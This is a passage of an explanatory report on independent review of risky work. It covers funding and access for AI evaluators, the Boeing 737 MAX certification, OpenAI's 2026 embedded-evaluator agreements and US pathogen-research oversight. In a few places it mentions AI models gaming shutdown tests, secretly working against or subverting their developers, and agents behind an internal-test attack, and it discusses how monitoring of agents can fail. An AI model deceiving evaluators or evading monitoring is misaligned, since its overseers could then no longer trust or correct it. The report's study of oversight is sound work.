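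Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to pay for AI assessments. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to rotate between companies and would have a protected way to report interference. Miles Brundage of AVERI has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding. A voluntary pool is better than direct payment because no single company could punish an assessor, but companies that disliked the results could still leave or agree to contribute less. A compulsory levy would prevent that, though it would need a law.

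Donors can pay for work that no client would order, such as an investigation into an accident. They can also lose interest, and a nonprofit with one dominant donor is about as dependent as a firm with one dominant client. Tax funding is steadier, but it exposes the reviewer to pressure from politicians who want the industry to grow or who dislike a particular finding.

Insurers are unusual because they lose money when a reviewer misses a fault that leads to a claim. In an early example, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to offer lower premiums to AI developers that pass credible assessments. They acknowledge that this would require clear liability laws and would be difficult because an AI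 accident might do damage worldwide. An insurer also has no reason to care about harm it will never have to pay for, including any disaster large enough to bankrupt it, so insurance is weakest for the accidents that containment institutions exist to prevent.

Under any of these arrangements, the fee has to cover the cost of a proper review. An outsider can check this without seeing confidential documents by estimating the hours and tests required and comparing their cost with the fee paid. In Gujarat, that comparison would have raised doubts about the audits before anyone did a back-check.

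## Giving reviewers access and the right to publish

A reviewer with a secure job and a proper fee can still miss a fault if the operator decides what she sees, or she may find it and have no right to tell anyone outside the company. Operators often grant access without the right to publish, or the reverse. For example, a laboratory might give an evaluator full access but require confidentiality, or hand over only a few files and let the evaluator publish anything about them.

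### What a reviewer needs

Working records are often more useful than the finished file, because a fault may show up only when the two are compared, as with the two versions of the consent form in Jesse Gelsinger's trial. For an AI model, the working records include training data and test logs. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. If a model lets people shut it down in a test, it may allow shutdown in general, or the developer may have trained it to pass that kind of test. An evaluator needs the training records to find out which.

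Reviewers also need access to the system itself, early enough for their findings to matter. Outside evaluators of AI used to get the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do the embedded work itself. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, since the agents responsible were in an internal test.

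Staff can tell a reviewer which records to ask for. They are less likely to do so if a manager is in the room or the company has to approve the conversation first.

Time is the easiest part of a reviewer's access to cut. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five working days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and narrowed its tests to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

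Evaluators should have the right to publish their conclusion and the evidence for it, and to say what the operator refused to show them. A statement that an evaluator found no sign of sabotage is reassuring if it read all the logs but worth very little if it asked for them and did not get them, so readers need to know which happened. Disclosing a refusal in general terms seldom reveals a secret, though it may embarrass the operator.

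### Why operators hold back

Operators have good reasons to limit access. An AI developer's training methods are valuable, and the people qualified to evaluate them may later work for a competitor. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies worry that evaluators on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. A report that describes a hole in a company's defences is also useful to attackers until someone fixes it. Hospitals have to protect patients' records, and any employer's internal messages contain personal matters unrelated to safety.

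Most of these dangers arise when information leaves the organization, so an operator can often deal with them without hiding anything from the reviewer. The reviewer can work on the operator's computers, agree not to join a competitor for a year or two, and delay publication until the operator has fixed the problems. Someone can remove names from patients' records before she reads them. But some information is dangerous in anyone's hands, such as a method for making a virus more transmissible, and then it is usually better to admit fewer reviewers than to show each of them less.

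An operator can also claim that a document contains trade secrets when its real reason for withholding it is to avoid embarrassment. If the operator alone decides what counts as a trade secret, outsiders cannot check the claim. One solution is to let a third person whom both sides trust read the disputed document and decide whether the reason applies. That person needs to be available within days, so that the reviewer can still use the document during her visit if the decision goes her way.

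### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has legal powers that no AI evaluator has, but it still failed to learn what it needed to know about the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA cannot check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf. This makes reasonable use of engineers who know the aircraft well. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. The FAA eventually delegated about 87% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

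The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed readings from two different kinds of sensor, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and one faulty sensor could set it off.

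On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control, and 189 people died. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019, killing 157.

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, the Transportation Department's inspector general (2021) found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions, so the FAA paid it little attention. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general's office that they had not known.

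A majority staff report on the design and certification of the MAX (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that Boeing had concealed important information. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as part of the existing system. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

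The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

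Those employees answered to both the FAA and Boeing, but only Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegation had given the FAA many representatives inside Boeing, but they were not an independent source of information.

The inspector general concluded that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That finding is compatible with the committee's account of concealment, because a process that relies on a manufacturer to describe its own changes can allow the manufacturer to make a large change sound small.

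The FAA could have demanded the simulator results or the revised design, but its certification engineers had no reason to know that either existed. An operator should therefore have a duty to report important changes without being asked, as well as a duty to provide documents on request. Congress imposed such a reporting duty on aircraft manufacturers in December 2020. An agreement with an AI evaluator could likewise require the developer to report any change to the model, its safeguards or its internal use that might affect an earlier conclusion.

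After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, so more information might not have been enough to prevent the second crash.

### Outside evaluators at AI developers in 2026

AI evaluators have to negotiate access because no American law requires developers to grant it. In 2026, OpenAI tried several arrangements with very different terms.

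After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, work at its offices. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that they initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. METR still published a detailed account in August that revealed the scale of the incident.

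In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and had to use company devices that stayed on the premises. The researchers found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

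OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public got a broad summary in October, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, which they could do in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore can't tell whether the redactions removed harmless details or the most serious finding. The two organisations expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

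METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used an intermediate arrangement. AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which private facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Under this arrangement the evaluator decides the public conclusions, but a company can still block publication of private facts that would make a conclusion convincing.

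On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- *Apollo Research* is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- *METR* is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.
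- *Transluce* is checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training.
- *Goodfire* is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. The blogger Zvi compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

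Anthropic announced its own programme in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators are to have employee-like access, which is more than OpenAI's assessors have. But Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also promised to let evaluators such as METR check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

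In the table, a dash marks a term that the published accounts discussed here leave open.

| Review | Team | Duration | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication | Right to describe limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face | 3 people | 6 days on site | Worked at OpenAI's offices with a main technical contact | METR published a detailed report | The report described limits of its method |
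| METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot | 2 people | 21 July to 11 August | Some technical staff; escort on site | Broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact | No independent right to disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people | 4 months | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information | Yes, including the effect of redactions |
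| METR at OpenAI, from November | — | — | Under arrangements to be agreed | May publish findings | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended in early 2027 | Researchers approved by OpenAI | No public results about internal-only models | Has said publicly that its access is below employee level |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings | — |
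| Accenture at Anthropic | — | — | Employee-like access promised | — | — |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo cannot easily check whether OpenAI complies, because it would have to see the withheld information to know why OpenAI withheld it.

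A special rule also covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published as fact. But if the logs for that week fall outside the agreed scope, the public may learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim without ever learning what the claim was.

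Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot, and calls this "meta-transparency". This right is a modest substitute for full access, but it makes it harder to present a weak review as a strong one.

### Three dismissals

Reviewers depend on people inside the company to answer their questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside review of the Hugging Face attack.

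In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing its intellectual property.

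OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

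Neither side has published anything that settles the matter. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen the evidence either. A company is entitled to dismiss an employee who leaks its secrets to an evaluator, but it could also use an accusation of leaking to get rid of one who was too honest with the evaluator.

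The effect on other employees may be the same either way. Someone who does not know which remark got a colleague fired will probably say as little as possible to the next evaluator. The researchers warned OpenAI's leaders that this was already happening. An operator could reduce the problem by giving employees who talk to evaluators written rules on what they may share, and by having an outsider judge any alleged breach before it dismisses them. Boeing's employees were similarly afraid to report pressure, and the FAA learned less as a result.

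### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, Sam Altman said that outside evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". Critics think the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before Apollo and the employee can have a substantive conversation.

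Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He is still glad they are happening, since no law forced OpenAI to allow them. The three dismissed researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls that evaluators were already haggling over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and that nobody could explain to him why they had to after what Altman had said.

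OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns with the industry. It also told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they hear informally.

The reply is fair but incomplete. AEF-1 covers the conditions for evaluations generally, and there is no agreement on how long an embedded team should stay or which internal messages it should read. A small pilot is a sensible way to test whether outsiders can keep secrets. But Altman's promise already set a standard, which is the access employees have, and OpenAI knows what that access includes.

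That standard needs some interpretation, because employees of a large company seldom have access to everything. In October, METR suggested more precisely that reviewers should have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Under this version, Apollo would not need to see OpenAI's sales figures, but it should be able to see whatever an OpenAI researcher would use to find out whether a model was deceiving its developers. A list of approved contacts and a ban on reading Slack are hard to reconcile with that level of access.

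In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo will have trouble testing some of the claims it agreed to test. For example, it is supposed to assess whether models have tried to subvert their developers while the company was using them internally, and records of one training run cannot show this. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

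OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's planned initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that he said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. The assessment has two stages, so a narrow first stage does not prove that the whole assessment will be narrow. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

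Apollo's right to describe its limits has already been useful, because outsiders learned about the dispute while the terms could still change. But they can't judge who is right from general statements about scope. They would need a dated list of what Apollo asked for, what it received, and the reason for each refusal. Keeping such a list takes almost no effort, and an evaluator can insist on the right to publish it before the work begins.

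## Getting dangerous research in front of reviewers

Rights of access help only once a review has begun, and most committees cannot begin one until somebody sends them a project. The person who knows the project best often has the least to gain from sending it.

American pathogen research has had this problem for years, although it has no shortage of reviewers. Suppose a university virologist wanted federal money in 2018 to make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Several people and bodies had a part in overseeing such work:

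1. *The virologist* described the experiment and its likely results in her application.
2. *The institutional biosafety committee (IBC)* on her campus decided whether the laboratory could do the work safely.
3. *Staff at the funding agency*, most likely NIH, decided whether the proposal needed special review.
4. *A panel at the health department* weighed the risk of a pandemic against the benefits of the research.
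5. *The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, a federal advisory committee, recommended what the rules should be. It did not normally review individual proposals.

Only the health department's panel had the specific job of judging whether such an experiment was worth the risk of a pandemic, and it could review only proposals that the funding agency referred to it.

### What a biosafety committee can see

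An IBC must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution. Under the NIH guidelines, it has to approve the safety precautions before work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids begins. Laboratories range from biosafety level 1, for harmless microbes, to level 4, for the most dangerous. The committee might decide that the altered flu virus needs level 3, then check that the laboratory has the right airflow, equipment and training.

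A committee can correctly judge that a laboratory is well equipped for an experiment, even if the experiment should not be done anywhere. The guidelines also apply only to institutions with NIH support, and they may not require a scientist who grows an unaltered virus from a bat to consult the committee, though many institutions would.

Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to publish the approved minutes of IBC meetings, so outsiders can read how a committee handled a project. Projects that never reached the committee do not appear in the minutes. Comparing the minutes with a laboratory's published papers would reveal some of these projects, but only after the experiments were over.

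The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the guidelines. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft, IBCs would also cover unmodified agents that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions. Institutions now register their committees and file yearly updates. They would instead give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. NIH would also prescribe a template for the minutes. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the current guidelines apply until NIH adopts a final version.

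### The 2017 framework, step by step

In 2012 two research teams published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In 2014 the US government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful, and NIH identified 21 affected projects. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended an extra review for a small subset of this research, and oversight regardless of who funded the work.

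In 2017 the health department adopted a review framework that covered only research it funded. The framework is usually called P3CO, after the White House guidance on "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. An enhanced one resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The framework excluded natural viruses, however dangerous, along with surveillance and activities associated with making vaccines.

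GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how a proposal moved through the system:

1. The funding agency put proposals through its ordinary grant review and screened those it was considering for funding.
2. Its staff decided whether a project was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in this research, a programme officer flagged possible cases and an internal committee decided which to refer.
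3. The department's panel assessed each referred project against eight criteria. For example, there had to be no safer method that would answer the question equally well.
4. The panel recommended whether to fund the project and on what conditions. The agency did not have to agree.
5. The agency made the decision, wrote any conditions into the grant and monitored compliance.

By September 2022 the panel had received three projects, all from NIAID and all involving influenza. Two dated from 2013 and had been affected by the pause. The panel reviewed them in 2018, and they went ahead. The third was apparently the only new case the screen had produced in five years. The panel found it acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after a revision removed the enhanced pathogen work.

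Three referrals may have been the right number, since the definition was narrow and the department's other agencies said they rarely or never funded such work. But the count alone cannot show whether it was, because it leaves out the proposals that staff considered and decided not to refer.

The department published descriptions of the reviewed projects once an agency had decided to fund them. It did not publish the panel members' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research, and that candid reviews needed confidentiality. GAO accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but the department had withheld so much that GAO could not judge whether the panel had the right expertise.

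### "Reasonably anticipated"

GAO's main criticism of the referral step was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that one was certain. Two honest programme officers could therefore make opposite decisions about the same proposal.

Officials from the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were adequate, though NIAID had instructed its staff in its own guidance to refer doubtful cases. GAO found that the department could not know whether NIH had wrongly kept any projects from the panel, though GAO did not identify one.

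GAO's criticism did not cover the independence of NIAID's committee, even though the committee belonged to the institute that wanted to fund the research. White House guidance had suggested giving such decisions to an office that did not report to the head of the funding body. Members of a committee inside the institute could still be conscientious, but each referral they made would delay a colleague's project.

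GAO recommended that the department define the phrase and publish more about its reviews. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that neither had been implemented as of December 2025, almost three years later.

### EcoHealth Alliance

The best-known project that NIH did not refer was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. About $600,000 of the grant went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

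NIH officials gave GAO two reasons for not referring the research. They said nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect humans, so the viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and that NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. Laboratory studies published in 2013 and 2015 had found that some horseshoe bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. Those findings fall well short of showing that the viruses infect people, but they illustrate how much the referral decision depended on the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen.

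EcoHealth's progress report for the second year described chimeras, viruses built from parts of different SARS-like viruses. NIH considered this a risk and added a grant condition requiring the researchers to stop work on the altered viruses if they grew faster than the originals by more than a specified amount. Despite this concern, NIH did not ask the department's panel for its opinion.

The rule depended on EcoHealth reporting what happened. The HHS Office of Inspector General's January 2023 audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards*, found that NIH had missed opportunities to oversee the research. One progress report was late, and NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after it was due (Bloomberg Law, *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says*, 2023). According to the audit, NIH learned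 only from this report that virus growth had passed the benchmark.

*NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped* reports that the inspector general also criticised NIH for ending the grant in 2020 without giving a valid reason or providing EcoHealth with the information it needed to appeal. The audit questioned $89,171 of EcoHealth's costs and made 15 recommendations. It examined grant management and did not establish where COVID-19 came from.

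GAO criticised a decision made before the research began, which relied on a forecast of the results. The inspector general criticised what happened once there were results to compare with the forecast. Under automatic referral, the project would have gone to the panel if virus growth passed the benchmark, without anyone at NIH having to reconsider the original decision, though somebody would still have had to chase the missing report.

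### The rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace P3CO and the separate rules on "dual use" research, which is legitimate research that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. It made researchers and their institutions more responsible for identifying risky projects. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the policy vastly expanded the agents and experiments that needed review and put substantial new burdens on universities.

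The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and much of it is harmless.) NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued that June, set out how the agency would terminate or suspend such projects.

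The replacement arrived more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research meets two conditions. First, it is meant to achieve, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects or helping it resist treatment. Second, it is capable of causing significant harm to society.

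Research that "could potentially" have such a result may still receive money after a review. The procedure has more steps than P3CO:

1. The investigator states in writing whether the project falls under either definition.
2. An official at her institution certifies that the application is truthful. If the project might qualify, an institutional committee of at least five experts works with her on an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
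3. The funding agency checks the statements for every proposal it is considering and looks for cases that the institution missed.
4. The investigator and the institutional committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
5. A single review body for the whole government examines both and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
6. If the agency funds the project, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

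Investigators who discover partway through a project that their work may meet the definition of dangerous research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This requirement fills part of the gap in the EcoHealth case. The new review body must also publish its members' names and an annual report, which P3CO did not require of the department's panel. Federal funding agencies set up the new body and government officials may sit on it, although it is called an "independent third-party" body.

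Most of this machinery was still missing in late 2026:

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspension of federal funding under the 2025 order | In force until agencies issue guidance and the new review system exists |
| July 2026 policy | Issued, and replaces the 2024 policy |
| Government-wide review body | Due by 18 October 2026; no public sign of it |
| Agencies' guidance to institutions | Due by 17 November 2026; no public sign of it |
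| Institutional committees and responsible officials | Due by 16 January 2027 |
| Select agent regulations | In force |
| NIH guidelines and public IBC minutes | In force |
| New NIH biosafety policy | Draft |
| General rules for privately funded research | A working group is to explore them |

A virologist with a borderline proposal therefore had no working way to get approval. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that such work stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements. A pause prevents experiments that people recognise as dangerous, but it doesn't stop a project whose investigator has wrongly decided that the pause doesn't apply.

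### Lists and expected results

A rule can define dangerous research by listing organisms or by describing results. The select agent programme uses a list. A laboratory can easily tell whether it has Ebola virus, and an inspector can check. But the government can list only organisms it already knows are dangerous.

In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told CDC about a planned experiment that could enhance SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. That November, CDC added certain combinations of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus to the list. The next year, researchers at Boston University reported combining two strains of SARS-CoV-2. The new entry did not cover their work because they had used no material from the original SARS virus.

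A list broad enough to catch every dangerous experiment can also obstruct the response to an outbreak. CDC could have listed SARS-CoV-2 itself, but then clinics would have had to report every positive sample, and only registered laboratories could have worked on vaccines and treatments that involved manipulating the virus. The law allowed emergency exemptions for at most 60 days.

The 2026 policy defines the research it covers by expected results, so it can apply to an organism that nobody has listed. But scientists do experiments because they don't know the results, so the policy includes outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. This wording is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but one reviewer might put the threshold at 1% and another at 10%. The policy does not define "substantial risk", though this phrase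 separates prohibited research from research that may go to review.

The two methods work better together. Anything on a short list could go to reviewers automatically, so researchers could not interpret the rules to suit themselves. A definition based on results could cover the rest. Published examples of borderline decisions would help researchers apply that definition consistently, as long as the examples did not reveal dangerous methods.

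### Who should make the referral?

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the decision to make investigators responsible. He argues that they are the ones who know the work, and that they notice an odd result months before it appears in a progress report.

They also have the most to lose from a referral. Under the new policy, an honest "yes" means extra paperwork, perhaps a 90-day wait and possibly no grant. Heavy penalties for false statements are supposed to balance this. An investigator or institution that makes one can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns of possible lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against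 the government.

But the policy also allows penalties for failing to recognise dangerous work. Frightened investigators may refer everything, which would bury the serious cases, while cynical ones may avoid looking closely at their own data. Treating honest mistakes much more leniently than lies, especially mistakes that investigators report themselves, would reduce both problems.

The institution and the funding agency check the researcher's statement, but they start from her description of the experiment, and both usually want the research to go ahead. An independent screener has less reason to overlook risks but will probably know less about the science, and reading every life sciences proposal would take a large staff.

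A sensible compromise is to let several people refer a project without anyone else's consent. The investigator would still have a duty to refer it, but an IBC member, a laboratory technician or a programme officer could also do so, and the reviewers could call in projects themselves. The P3CO panel could not call in projects and had to wait for the funding agency to refer them.

### Sampling the projects that nobody referred

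The 2026 policy allows the new review body to audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative statements each year. In a negative statement, an investigator declares that her project does not qualify. P3CO had no equivalent, and these audits may be the new policy's most useful addition.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators file 10,000 negative statements in a year and 20 of them are wrong. Auditors who check 25% of the statements will find about five of the errors, if they recognise every one they see. The other 15 projects will go ahead, so sampling is a poor way to catch any particular one. But from those five errors the auditors can estimate that there are about 20 in total. The department never had such an estimate under P3CO.

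Sample size matters when errors are rare. With 20 errors, a 25% sample is almost certain to include at least one. A 2% sample has about a one in three chance, so it would usually include none, and officials might wrongly conclude that the screen was working. The policy sets a maximum but no minimum, and it says only that the review body "may" do the audits, so a body that audited nothing would still comply.

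Auditors could get more from the same effort by checking a larger share of projects in riskier fields, such as influenza and coronavirus research, and a smaller random share of everything else. They would also need to look beyond the application, for example by reading laboratory notebooks or talking to staff, because an investigator may have left out the worrying part of the experiment.

Even a perfect audit would cover only people who had filed a statement. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report potentially dangerous work even when someone else pays for it, but the policy only encourages fully private laboratories to follow similar procedures. GAO found in 2023 that White House officials could not tell it how much enhanced pathogen research was privately funded. Unless a fully private laboratory uses a listed agent, the government may not know it exists.

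### Does a broad definition stop useful work?

Many scientists object that the new policy will obstruct research that protects people. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings that restricting carefully regulated experiments could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter rules worry that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

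The list of outcomes explains the objection. Researchers adapt viruses to mice to test vaccines, which changes the hosts the viruses infect. They also grow viruses with a drug to learn how resistance develops. P3CO excluded activities associated with making vaccines. The new policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but it has no equally clear exclusion for the earlier research. A cautious university might halt a harmless project because no one is willing to sign the form.

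The virologist Ian Lipkin and the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* in August 2026 that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, replies that they have confused ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind. He writes that the controversy was only ever about the dangerous kind, and challenges them to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that such work helped to produce.

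GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 review of the evidence, and seven said that risky gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped lead to vaccines and treatments. One said that researchers had used it to grow SARS-CoV-2 quickly in cell culture for testing a COVID-19 vaccine. Another said it had no practical benefit, because companies develop treatments against diseases found in nature. GAO defined risky research more broadly than P3CO did, so some of the experts may have been thinking of experiments that P3CO didn't cover.

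Wain-Hobson's distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer the objection. A ban on dangerous experiments does little harm if everybody can recognise them. The scientists object that nervous officials will treat harmless projects as dangerous, and his challenge to name a vaccine does not address that. Narrowing the definition would also be risky, since P3CO's narrow definition is one reason the EcoHealth grant never reached the panel.

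A broad definition would be easier to defend if reviewers could clear an obviously harmless project in a week, because scientists would lose little by referring it. The policy provides for reviews within 30 days, but only for emergencies and national security. Other projects may wait three months once a review body exists, and none does yet.

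## Testing whether reviewers do their work

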